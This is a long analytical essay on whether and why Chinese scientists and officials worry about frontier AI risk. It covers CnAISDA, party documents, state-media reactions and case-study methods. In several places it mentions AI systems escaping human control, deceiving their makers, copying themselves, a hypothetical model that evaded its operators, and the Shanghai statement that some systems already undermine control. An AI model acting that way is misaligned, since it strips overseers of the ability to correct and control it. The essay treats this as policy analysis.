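Contacts with foreign scientists multiplied after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In May 2023 leading Chinese academics and business figures signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. In June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence hosted a full day of discussion on frontier safety with Western guests. In October Yao and Xue wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, asking big technology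 companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The first IDAIS meeting followed soon after.

Britain invited China to the Bletchley Park summit in November, despite considerable controversy. The British and American governments used the summit to announce the first AI safety institutes, state bodies that test models for dangerous abilities, and this gave the Chinese experts something specific to ask for.

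The first sign that they would get it came in June 2024, when several Chinese panellists at the Beijing Academy's conference responded warmly to the idea of a Chinese institute. That month Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". Other groups, which also seemed to be bidding for the role, opened institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's AI safety institute. In a speech at the United Nations in September, Zeng showed a slide that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but months passed without an official announcement.

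CnAISDA finally launched in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Xue's institute at Tsinghua hosted the event with the Shanghai Qizhi Institute, and Fu described CnAISDA in the South China Morning Post as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes. Its founders still raised the question of whether advanced AI might be hard to control, which other governments were dropping. France and India had announced their own institutes in January without discussing it. The document CnAISDA shared in Paris called for early-warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese version keeps both adjectives but calls only for warnings, without mentioning thresholds.

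As of June 2025, CnAISDA did not appear to have any staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA is a network of existing organizations, including the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and its listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua. Some members test models, but CnAISDA itself does not, and it imposes no requirements on Chinese developers. Singer and colleagues could not tell which ministry had backed it. They also noted that its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

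### From the professors to the party

An institute like that could mean only that the experts had won a platform. Sheehan's 2024 article is about the harder step of getting the party leadership to share their concerns, and he begins with whom officials listen to. Company executives often dominate American debates over AI policy, while in China academics fill the government's advisory bodies and ministries consult them as policy develops. When Yao gives a warning, officials therefore hear it from someone they already take seriously.

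Sheehan then traces how the demand that AI remain under human control reached China's top leaders. It was in the 2021 norms from Xue's committee, which were soft law from a single ministry. In October 2023 Xi made almost the same demand in his Global AI Governance Initiative. A few weeks later, China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and former AI researcher, to Bletchley. In July 2024 the party's leaders called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in the decision of their Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead.

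The Chinese word in that last phrase is *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", so Sheehan infers its meaning from the surrounding clauses. The leaders put the phrase in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety and biological hazards, and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. He concludes that they had large-scale threats to public safety in mind, not censorship. Later commentaries were less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an official called in People's Daily for research into "frontier safety technology".

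This is careful reading, but it shows only that the leaders adopted the scientists' vocabulary and put it in roughly the right place. The party might have arrived at "human control" without the scientists. For years its leaders had wanted AI to be "controllable", which Sheehan thinks mainly meant that China should control its own AI. When Colville asked him how well the leaders understood the technology, Sheehan said that "we don't really know" and that one has to infer it from whom they listen to.

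### Safety talk as a ticket

The strategic reading is consistent with nearly all of this history. Governments are starting to write international rules for AI, partly at meetings about safety. A country that talks about safety gets into those meetings, where it can resist rules that would hold back its industry. As long as the meetings produce only declarations, it gives up very little by talking about safety.

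Sheehan takes this seriously. Chinese officials had repeatedly said they feared exclusion from international governance, and the Bletchley Declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories. Singer and colleagues call CnAISDA "a passport to important conversations" for the party leadership and think the government backed it mainly because it wanted to take part.

By 2026 China was also organizing its own meetings. *Трябва да гарантираме, че ИИ винаги ще е под човешки контрол* (2026), a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa based on agency copy, describes the July conference in Shanghai where Xi spoke about human control of AI. Foreign minister Wang Yi and representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement there to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in the city. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) calls for urgent action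 on the "unfair distribution of power" in AI. Lim's *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (2026), published in the Straits Times, sums up Beijing's aim as an equal say in setting standards.

Scientists make the same combination of demands. In April 2026, sixteen Chinese scientific societies issued a statement that declared security the baseline for AI research and also opposed "technological hegemony" and exclusive "small circles", according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*. A few weeks earlier, the association they belong to had joined a boycott of a leading AI conference whose organizers had barred some Chinese scholars from submitting papers, citing an American sanctions list. A Chinese scientific body's warning may therefore reflect a grievance against the United States as much as fear of AI.

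The simple version of the strategic reading does not easily explain events in 2025. Donald Trump rescinded his predecessor's AI order within hours of taking office, and Vice President JD Vance said at the Paris summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". If China talked about safety to gain entry to Western-led meetings, such talk had just become less useful. But Chinese officials became more explicit about catastrophe that spring. In March the ambassador in Washington spoke of opening Pandora's box, and the Politburo's study session followed in April. China may have hoped to lead where the Americans had withdrawn, which would fit the strategic reading. But a reading that fits whether or not Washington cares about safety is hard to test.

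### When safety means the Party's safety

Colville, a researcher at China Media Project, makes a different criticism. He thinks Chinese officials sincerely care a great deal about AI safety, but that they most want to protect the Party.

His main evidence is the CAC's standards, which list 31 risks. A company must file its model with the CAC and meet these standards before it can legally launch a chatbot in China. One set of sample test questions, which a key body in drafting the standards helped to write, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible "terrorism and extremism". Negative foreign opinion of China appears as a national security risk. The standards had been in preparation since February 2024, so the companies that signed the pledge on AI *anquan* that December knew what their regulator meant by the word.

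Colville was answering by name Sheehan, Singer and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." He also pointed out that some lists of catastrophic AI risks include authoritarian governments using AI to shape public opinion. By that definition, a chatbot that passes the Chinese tests may contribute to catastrophic risk.

Colville and Sheehan disagree less than they seem to. Colville has shown what the CAC tests chatbots for, and Sheehan has shown that party leaders listed AI risk alongside epidemics and unsafe food. Both can be right, since the CAC polices chatbots' answers about Taiwan and also guided the framework that covers the risk of machines competing with humans for control. Sheehan told Colville in 2024 that the CAC was testing models and adjusting what counted as unacceptable content every day and every week, so the two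 largely agree about where the regulator's daily effort goes.

### The quarrel over slowing down

Chinese state media also interpret Americans' actions as strategic. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked leading AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him. But Amodei also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, crack down on smuggling and restrict remote access to data centres abroad (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

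Global Times responded the next day with an editorial that described the essay as a plan to contain China, which NDTV reported under the headline *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. China Daily followed on 14 September. Its editors saw a "coordinated play" to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors keen on American AI, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. They also called the push "self-serving", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. They argued that curbs on chips had failed to stop Chinese companies, so the Americans were moving on to software.

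The longest version of the argument, and a decent one, is Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026). Anthropic's plans to list on the stock market at around $2 trillion had become public the day before the essay appeared. The reporters wrote that the company, which had bought computing power for years ahead, was not slowing down itself. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told them that the leading companies wanted to complete "the shift from racers to rule-setters". Liu Dian of Fudan University said that established companies can absorb the cost of audits and safety tests more easily than newcomers.

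The reporters also proposed judging whether a company truly believes in slowing down by how it behaves. The Chinese government would struggle to pass this test, since it has been pushing since early 2026 to put AI into every industry.

Chinese state media and officials were angrier at the people giving the warnings than at the warnings themselves. Global Times warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control". A China Daily editorial called for the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone". The same day, TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework, which mentions AI's tendency towards "recursive self-improvement" (AI improving itself), one of Amodei's reasons for caution. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering" that Monday, but on Tuesday he called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control",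 as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported.

Chinese officials would probably have rejected a slowdown tied to chip controls however dangerous they thought AI was, so we can infer little from their rejection about how worried they are. The Global Times editorial is better evidence for the strategic reading, because it presents loss of control as a reason to include China.

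### Warnings in Chinese

The strategic reading is weakest when the speaker has no foreign audience. Karson Elmgren, who co-wrote the history of CnAISDA, makes this point in his newsletter Logogram. He is arguing against people who assume China has no debate about AI risk. One of them, the American defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, told a congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" there.

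Most of the warnings Elmgren cites are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms, and many come from speeches given only to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. If the warnings were an operation to fool foreigners, he writes, it was incredibly incompetent and mainly affected public opinion in China.

He concedes it is plausible that some experts comment on AI safety, or even publish papers about it, largely to position themselves among the world's farsighted technologists. He thinks this is more likely the more recent and less substantive their engagement is. He also concedes that prominent people may repeat a message because they were told to. One of the scientists he discusses, Zhang Bo, is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, which gives Zhang a commercial reason to emphasize it.

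Elmgren's reply is more convincing for scientists than for the government. CnAISDA would do badly on his test, since its founders launched it in Paris and its website seems to exist only in English. A speech in Chinese can be strategic too, because a laboratory head who calls for more safety research may want funding for it. But that strategy only makes sense if the officials who control the funding are willing to pay for safety, which would be a sign of some concern higher up.

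### Telling the accounts apart

If nearness to the frontier explains concern about AI risk, concern should rise after problems with Chinese models, especially among the people who work on them. Public statements can't settle whether this happens, because developers have reasons to keep quiet. Useful evidence would be internal, such as the test results Chinese laboratories gave regulators and what the regulators did in response.

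The expert-network explanation needs stronger evidence than scientists giving warnings and officials later using similar words. Such evidence might be an adviser's draft reaching a ministry, or a finding that scientists with foreign contacts became worried earlier than equally able colleagues without them. That comparison could still mislead, since people who are already worried are the most likely to accept an invitation to a dialogue on AI safety. American sanctions and Chinese boycotts may provide a better test. If concern depends on foreign contacts, it should weaken where the sanctions and boycotts are cutting those contacts off.

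If the strategic reading is right, safety language should follow the diplomatic calendar, be stronger abroad than at home, and stop where it would require China to give something up. A binding rule that held back a Chinese developer because its system might escape control would be evidence against this reading. CNA reports that China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, so such evidence could appear.

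The accounts can also be true together, and CnAISDA is the clearest example. Yao and Xue wanted a platform for a worry that Singer and colleagues consider authentic, the leadership wanted a seat in international discussions, and CnAISDA served both purposes. R1 had come out weeks before the launch, so CnAISDA's representatives spoke for a country whose models now mattered. The accounts lead to different predictions when safety gets in the way of growth. Advisers with real influence might then persuade the government to hold back a Chinese model. Officials who had only wanted the seat would ignore that advice unless an accident at home had already frightened them.

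## What one country can show about culture

### A constant cannot explain a change

In 2022, the danger of losing control of AI was not part of mainstream policy discussion in China. In 2024, an official framework named it as a risk. Chinese people had inherited the same classics, proverbs and family customs in both years, and something that stays constant cannot by itself explain a change. Their heritage alone therefore can't have caused the new warnings. This is also true of flattering cultural explanations, such as those that cite the advice to think of danger in times of safety, because that advice was already ancient in 2022.

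The argument counts most against the strong claim, that heritage is enough to prevent serious concern. Anyone who holds that claim must say that the concern isn't real or that the heritage has worn away. The weak claim, that heritage lowers or delays concern, is consistent with a rise in concern.

The effect of a shared culture would be just as hard to assess if China had been unconcerned about frontier AI risk. King, Keohane and Verba (1994) explain in *Determining What to Observe* that researchers cannot assess the effect of a cause that never varies. Their example is David Laitin, a political scientist who wanted to know how Islam affected politics in Somalia. Everyone there was Muslim and spoke Somali, and nearly everyone had a nomadic heritage and knew the same poetry, so any attitude that Somalis shared could have come from any of these. Laitin turned instead to the Yoruba of Nigeria,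 who include both Muslims and Christians. People in mainland China likewise share a Confucian background, a ruling party and a system of censorship, any of which could explain an attitude they share.

Adding more countries with the same heritage would not solve this. In 1956, Inkeles and Rossi found that people in several industrialized countries ranked occupations by prestige in much the same order, and attributed this to industrialization. Other researchers then found a similar order in the non-industrialized Philippines and Indonesia. Someone who found low concern about AI in China, Japan and Korea and attributed it to their Confucian heritage would be making the same kind of inference, and would need to check whether concern was also low in countries without that heritage.

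With one country and several possible causes, the difficulty is arithmetical. King, Keohane and Verba show this with a single observation and two unknowns:

35 = 3*b*₁ + 5*b*₂

In the equation 3*b*₁ + 5*b*₂ = 35, the numbers 3 and 5 are the amounts of two causes present in the case, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the strengths of those causes, and 35 is the outcome. The equation holds if *b*₁ is 10 and *b*₂ is 1, or if they are 5 and 4. It also holds if they are −10 and 13, in which case the first cause reduces the outcome. If the first cause is Confucian heritage, the second is nearness to the frontier, and the outcome is China's level of concern, then the same level of concern is consistent with a heritage that raises it or with one that lowers it sharply while nearness to the frontier more than offsets the reduction.

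Comparing parts of one country can help separate the effect of one cause from the effects of others if the parts differ in that cause but are otherwise similar, as China's rice and wheat regions are. More detail about the country as a whole won't help separate these effects.

Commentators have already used Confucianism to explain both economic stagnation and growth. Early in the twentieth century the German sociologist Max Weber concluded that China's traditions had not created the conditions for modern capitalism, and many Chinese reformers also thought that Confucian values held the country back. Then Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore grew rich. In February 1980 the China scholar Roderick MacFarquhar published "The Post-Confucian Challenge" in The Economist, and Zurndorfer counts him among the first to discuss Confucianism's part in that success in the press. The futurist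 Herman Kahn, as Tu reports, thought the Confucian ethic would give all "neo-Confucian" societies potentially higher growth rates than other cultures. The later growth does not necessarily contradict Weber, because he also wrote that the Chinese would probably be quite capable of taking over capitalism once others had developed it. A tradition might hinder people from inventing something and help them to adopt it. But Kahn and MacFarquhar were writing when the growth was already under way, so that growth could not test their explanation.

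### What a constant can still do

Weber's distinction points to one way an unchanging culture can still matter. Suppose people in one country become alarmed after two serious AI incidents, and people in another only after five. The incidents explain why concern eventually rises in both countries, and the different thresholds explain why it rises later in the second. Someone who studied only the second country would see concern jump after the fifth incident and might never suspect that a threshold was involved.

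Culture could also affect how strongly people react to each incident. Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, uses the term "antecedent condition" for something that activates or magnifies a cause. For example, sunshine makes grass grow, but only if there is some rain. He points out that we could also say rain makes grass grow if there is some sunshine, so which one we call the cause is partly a matter of wording. Similarly, news of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment may worry both people who grew up with *The Terminator* and people who grew up with Doraemon, but frighten the first group more.

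Finally, the culture may be changing, but too slowly to explain a rise in concern that took only a few years. The party has been reviving Confucius for decades, and young Chinese people have watched many American films. A culture that could change within a few years could hardly be called inherited. Officials can change which parts of the tradition they quote within a year, but that is a policy decision, and something else must explain why they made it.

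So the constancy argument rules out heritage as the sole cause of the rise and leaves open whether it acted as a brake.

### A hard case or an easy one?

A single country tests a theory best when the result there could seriously weaken the theory. The political scientist Harry Eckstein introduced the *crucial case*, one that "must closely fit a theory" if anyone is to have confidence in the theory. Few real cases are that decisive. Gerring's *Techniques for Choosing Cases* describes two weaker and more common versions. In a *most-likely case*, all other factors favour the outcome the theory predicts, so failure to find that outcome counts against the theory. In a *least-likely case*, all other factors work against the outcome, so finding it anyway supports the theory.

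His example of a least-likely case is Chinese. Lily Tsai argued that villages with strong religious or family networks are better governed. Li Settlement, in Fujian province, had such networks, and although it was poor, it had paved roads with drainage ditches, which were rare in rural China. Most other explanations for good roads didn't apply there, so the networks looked like a more convincing explanation.

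China as a whole is close to a most-likely case for the strong claim. It has the Confucian heritage, and its government badly wants economic growth and expects AI to deliver it. Its developers were mostly behind the Americans, so a slowdown looked likely to help a rival. All of this should have kept concern low. If serious concern arose anyway, the strong claim failed even though economic and competitive pressures also favored the outcome it predicted.

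Gerring thinks one country can be strong evidence against a theory of this kind, because a single case can nearly always refute a theory more easily than confirm it if the theory allows no exceptions. An older theory held that countries were politically stable only if their people were fairly homogeneous or their social divisions cut across one another. In the Netherlands the divisions reinforced one another, yet the country was peaceful, and many scholars take Arend Lijphart's study of it as a refutation. Gerring adds that supporters of such a theory can respond that it was only ever probabilistic. Defending the strong claim about AI in this way reduces it to the weak claim.

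But China is a weak test if the evidence consists of public statements. The party controls the press, and its approval matters to anyone who runs a university or a state laboratory. If it wanted the world to hear Chinese warnings about AI, it would need only a few dozen people to give them, whether or not they were worried.

Serious concern about frontier AI risk in Taiwan would in one respect be stronger evidence against the strong claim than the same concern on the mainland, because Mao damaged the cultural heritage there. However, Taiwan has no general-purpose model at the frontier.

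China may even be an unfair test of the weak claim. Van Evera warns that a valid theory can fail a test if other forces cancel the effect it predicts. Chinese scientists had close contact with worried colleagues abroad, and Chinese companies were catching up with the frontier. If both of these conditions raised concern, they could have hidden a calming effect of culture. High concern in China therefore counts much more against the strong claim than against the weak one.

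### Hoops and smoking guns

Researchers can also look within a case for evidence of the process that each explanation describes, a method called process tracing. Van Evera sorts tests by whether the prediction is *certain*, meaning that the theory must be wrong if the prediction fails, and whether it is *unique*, meaning that no other theory predicts the same thing.

A *hoop test* checks a prediction that must hold if a claim is true, but could also hold if the claim is false. A murder suspect who was out of the state on the day of the crime is innocent, but being in town doesn't prove him guilty. The strong claim predicts that people steeped in the tradition won't be seriously worried. Taken literally, it has already failed this test, since Gan and Zhao are both alarmed. A more charitable version is that heritage prevents the worry from spreading beyond a few individuals. That version fails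 if many senior scientists are sincerely worried.

The expert-network explanation also faces a hoop test, since it can be true only if scientists asked for human control of AI before the leadership did. The expert committee's 2021 norms came two years before Xi's initiative, so the explanation passes, but passing gives it only a little support.

A *smoking-gun test* uses a prediction that is unique but not certain. A suspect caught holding a smoking gun is almost certainly guilty, but most murderers are never caught that way. For the cultural explanation, a smoking gun might be an internal memo in which a Chinese regulator rejected a safety rule on the grounds that fear of machines was a Western way of thinking. For genuine concern, it might be an order to delay a profitable Chinese model because it had evaded its operators. Not finding either document in the public record proves very little,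 because Chinese ministries don't publish such papers.

Even smoking-gun evidence may have another explanation. Van Evera recalls a secret meeting in December 1912 at which Kaiser Wilhelm II talked of war with his military chiefs. Some historians took it as proof that the German elite plotted the First World War, while critics replied that the Kaiser often vented by saying things he didn't mean. Likewise, the regulator in the imaginary memo might have used philosophy as an excuse to protect a local company. Or the order to delay the model might have been a response to its politically awkward answers, with safety given as a more respectable reason.

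A *doubly decisive test* would settle the matter either way, as clear security camera footage of a bank robbery would show whether a suspect did it. A full transcript of the Politburo's study session on AI might come close to settling what the leaders fear. Most real evidence consists of what Van Evera calls *straws in the wind*, which make an explanation slightly more or less likely without settling the matter. Xi's remark that AI should stay under human control is an example, because it is consistent with all the rival accounts.

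Mahoney adds that doubts about the evidence can turn a hoop test or a smoking-gun test into a straw-in-the-wind test. This is a common problem with evidence from China. If we were sure that a scientist who signed a statement meant it, the signature would make the strong claim fail its hoop test, but the more we doubt the scientist's sincerity, the less the signature counts. Censorship also weakens silence as evidence.

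### What each account predicts

Van Evera advises researchers to explain and defend their predictions, because many disputes that seem to be about evidence are really about what a theory predicted. None of the accounts of Chinese concern included a list of predictions, so those in the following table are reconstructions.

| Account | Scientists | Official texts | Conduct | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
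| Strong cultural claim | Hardly any are sincerely worried, even among those who know the technology well | Catastrophic risk is missing, or appears only as borrowed wording | No costly measures against loss of control | Little worry, even among well-informed people |
| Weak cultural claim | Some are worried, but fewer or later than similar colleagues in the West | Warnings appear, but only after stronger prompting | Slower or lighter measures than in a Western country with the same incentives | Less worry than among equally informed people elsewhere |
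| Structural explanation | Those with foreign contacts or first-hand experience of frontier models worry first | Warnings grow as models improve and worried advisers gain access | Measures follow accidents at home and expert advice, and weaken where growth is at stake | Worry follows news and experience of AI, whatever the heritage |
| Strategic reading | They warn mainly in front of foreigners and along official lines | Warnings follow the diplomatic calendar and are stronger abroad | Measures stop where they would cost China something | No particular level of worry, since the intended audience is abroad |

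Conduct that requires little sacrifice is poor evidence for choosing between these accounts. The strong claim and the strategic reading both predicted that China would do little to restrain its developers, and the structural explanation allows for it because officials want growth. Measures that required a large sacrifice would count heavily against both the strong claim and the strategic reading, provided that the measures were really about loss of control.

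Culture should be easiest to see in public opinion, because ordinary people are more representative of a country's heritage than scientists or officials. Scientists are few and unusual, and many trained abroad or work closely with foreigners, while officials have jobs to protect. But the weak claim predicts how the public in China compares with the public elsewhere, so a survey of China alone can't test it.

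The strategic reading explains why officials talk about AI risk but almost nothing about what people believe, so it is compatible with the strong claim. In fact, anyone who defends the strong claim today needs something like the strategic reading to explain why Chinese warnings exist.

### A worked example

The Chinese evidence favors one account over another to the extent that it would be more likely if that account were true. Gerring quotes an illustration from the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach. If a soothsayer predicts that you will meet a dark stranger, and you do, you'll be unimpressed. If she also gave the correct number of hairs on the stranger's head, you would have to reconsider, because she could hardly have guessed that. Beach and Pedersen, in *Process-Tracing Methods*, apply this Bayesian reasoning to evidence from within a single case.

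The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose there are three possibilities: the strong claim is true, the weak claim is true, or culture has no effect. We give each a prior probability of one third because we have no reason to prefer any of them. The evidence is China's engagement with frontier AI risk, which consists of the scientists' joint warnings since 2023 and the official texts that have named loss of control since 2024.

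If the strong claim were true, this engagement would be surprising, so we assign it a probability of 0.05. If the weak claim were true, China might or might not have engaged, so we assign 0.5. If culture had no effect, we assign 0.7, which is less than 1 because a government eager for growth might have ignored the subject anyway. Since the three possibilities have equal priors, the posterior probability of each is its number above divided by the sum of all three, 1.25. The strong claim's posterior is therefore 0.05 / 1.25, or 0.04.

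| Possibility | Prior | Probability of the engagement | Posterior | Posterior if 0.05 becomes 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong claim | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Weak claim | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| No cultural effect | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

On the first set of numbers, the probability of the strong claim falls from 0.33 to 0.04. Because the probabilities must add up to one, this drop raises the weak claim from 0.33 to 0.40, even though the evidence slightly favours the view that culture has no effect over the weak claim.

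The evidence favours no effect over the weak claim by only 0.7 to 0.5, a ratio of 1.4. Starting from even odds, we would need seven independent cases as informative as China, all pointing the same way, to reach odds of ten to one. The usual list of Confucian-heritage societies has only six members, and they are hardly independent, since their people read one another's news and attend the same summits.

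The weak claim survives easily because it doesn't specify how much heritage lowers concern. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted how far the stars near the sun would appear to shift during the eclipse of 1919, so the observations could have clearly contradicted it. A similarly testable version of the weak claim might be that heritage cuts the chance of engagement from 0.7 to 0.2. Using 0.2 instead of 0.5 would make its posterior probability 0.21, and the Chinese evidence would count heavily against it.

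The last column of the table shows how the strategic reading changes the result. Suppose that a government with no real fear of AI catastrophe would still have had good diplomatic reasons to talk about it, and that its scientists would have gone along. Engagement would then be much less surprising under the strong claim, so we raise its probability under that claim from 0.05 to 0.40. Diplomatic motives might raise the other two probabilities as well, but we leave them unchanged here. The strong claim then ends with a probability of 0.25, not far below its initial one third. If engagement were equally likely under all three possibilities, we would learn nothing from it and each would stay at one third.

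The first probability doesn't need to be precise. If the other two numbers stay the same, the strong claim has less than a one in ten chance of being true as long as that probability is under about 0.13. The conclusion therefore depends on whether these warnings would have appeared more often than that if China were unworried. A speech to foreign delegates might easily have included a line about human control even then. It is harder to see why a scientist would have warned his own colleagues, in Chinese, for years before officials took an interest.

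## Whether Chinese scientists share the concern

Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence raised the subject long before officials took an interest. In 2015, two years before China set its goal of leading the world in AI, he wrote an article about a "superbrain" that could match or surpass the human brain. According to Logogram, he saw no fundamental barrier to building it, partly because machines could run without rest, cooperate at any scale and improve themselves. He thought that by 2025 people would know whether machines could surpass them.

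The article shows that Huang took superintelligence seriously, but not that it frightened him. He hoped a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than humanity and that people would merge into its evolution, though he admitted that they might meet devils rather than angels. Song's argument predicts roughly this calm about humanity's rank. But many Californians have hoped for the same merger without drawing on Daoism, and Huang ended his article with a quotation from Alan Turing, translated into Classical Chinese.

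In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on countermeasures against the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can. They traced the risks to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the "uncontrollability of consciousness". Elmgren, in Logogram, thinks these correspond roughly to the categories Western researchers were already using, but he also finds the paper muddled. For example, it proposes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, then calls this extremely difficult in the next paragraph. Still, the paper appeared a year before ChatGPT, when a Chinese scientist had little to gain from worrying about AGI.

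More Chinese scientists voiced concern in 2023. Huang signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In July, Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term, because people had not found a way to protect themselves from AI that exploited their weaknesses.

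That speech was for foreigners, but Chinese scientists have also raised the concern with domestic audiences. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had briefed Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018, wrote two articles that winter for newspapers run by the Central Party School and the party's publicity department. He mentioned the "extinction of humanity" as a risk of AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs an AGI institute in Beijing, spoke about loss of control to delegates of China's top political advisory body. Both examples come from *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Party editors would not have printed Gao's articles if the subject had been off limits, so by then scientists didn't need great courage to raise it, though they didn't have to raise it either.

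### The five dialogues

Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI labs, has organised the later ones with local partners.

| Meeting | Hosts | Signatories working in mainland China | What they asked for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
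| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI, Ditchley Foundation | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang (then chairman of the Beijing Academy) | Registration of powerful models, independent audits, immediate shutdown of systems that cross red lines, a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy | Thirteen, including Huang Tiejun, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zhang Peng (head of Zhipu AI) and Li Hang (head of research at ByteDance) | A ban on systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, deceive their makers, or enable cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
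| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Twelve, including Tang Jie (chief scientist of Zhipu AI) and two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory | An international body of safety authorities, early-warning thresholds, proof of safety from developers, global research funds |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zhu Yibo (co-founder of the start-up Stepfun) and others | Safety assurance from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, research on AI that is safe by design |
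| London, 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and others | Joint action by states against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, stronger safeguards on frontier models |

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research group, published the first statement in English and Chinese in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories thought AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and they saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether".

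The Chinese text is if anything stronger than the English, whereas the strategic reading would predict a milder one. In English, the signatories believe AI "may pose" an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese uses 将, which normally means "will". In English, developers should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems won't cross the red lines. In Chinese, they must do so to obtain the regulators' approval. These differences may only be a translator's choices, but they don't soften the text for readers at home.

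In Beijing the scientists named specific red lines, having previously called for them only in general terms. On the second day they presented their list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), a notice from FAR AI. That account comes from the organisers, who were unlikely to report indifference.

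The Berggruen Institute, where Song works, co-hosted the meeting in Venice. Gardels quotes the statement at length in his Noema article *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The signatories wrote that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and could happen "at any time". They wanted developers of the most advanced systems to submit a *safety case*, a documented argument that the design makes serious harm unlikely, as engineers do in other dangerous industries. They also wanted states to have technical means, possibly built into the chips, to check one another's claims.

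In Shanghai the signatories began to describe the danger as present, writing that "some AI systems today already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI, in its *Special Edition* (2025), interprets this as a heightened sense of urgency. In London they focused mainly on misuse and mentioned loss of control among the broader challenges ahead. They predicted that within a year groups with minimal technical skill would have some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). This shift may have been tactical rather than a change in what the scientists feared, since states can agree more easily to stop terrorists than to restrain their own companies.

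A joint statement is a compromise, so its signatories may not hold every view in it. For example, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang both signed the 2023 demand that a third of research budgets go to safety. *The State of AI Safety in China* found that when Chinese experts spoke for themselves about a minimum for companies, these two and the investor Kai-Fu Lee gave figures between 10 and 20 percent. That is still a great deal of money, but it suggests the statements express a little more alarm than some signatories feel.

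But some of the demands would be awkward for China. The signatories at Ditchley Park wanted governments to register powerful models, including open-source copies and modified versions. Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download and modify, as Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* pointed out in September 2026. A scientist who only wanted to help Chinese diplomacy would have had no reason to ask for such a register.

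### Disagreements over the remedy

The worried scientists don't agree on what to do. In 2024 Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, following the diagonal of a graph with one on each axis. The law could in principle require a laboratory to stop until safety caught up, but neither safety nor capability has an agreed unit, so nobody can say how far a model's safety lags behind. The lack of a measure may be part of the law's appeal to officials. In 2025 a director at the growth-minded National Development and Reform Commission praised it as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety.

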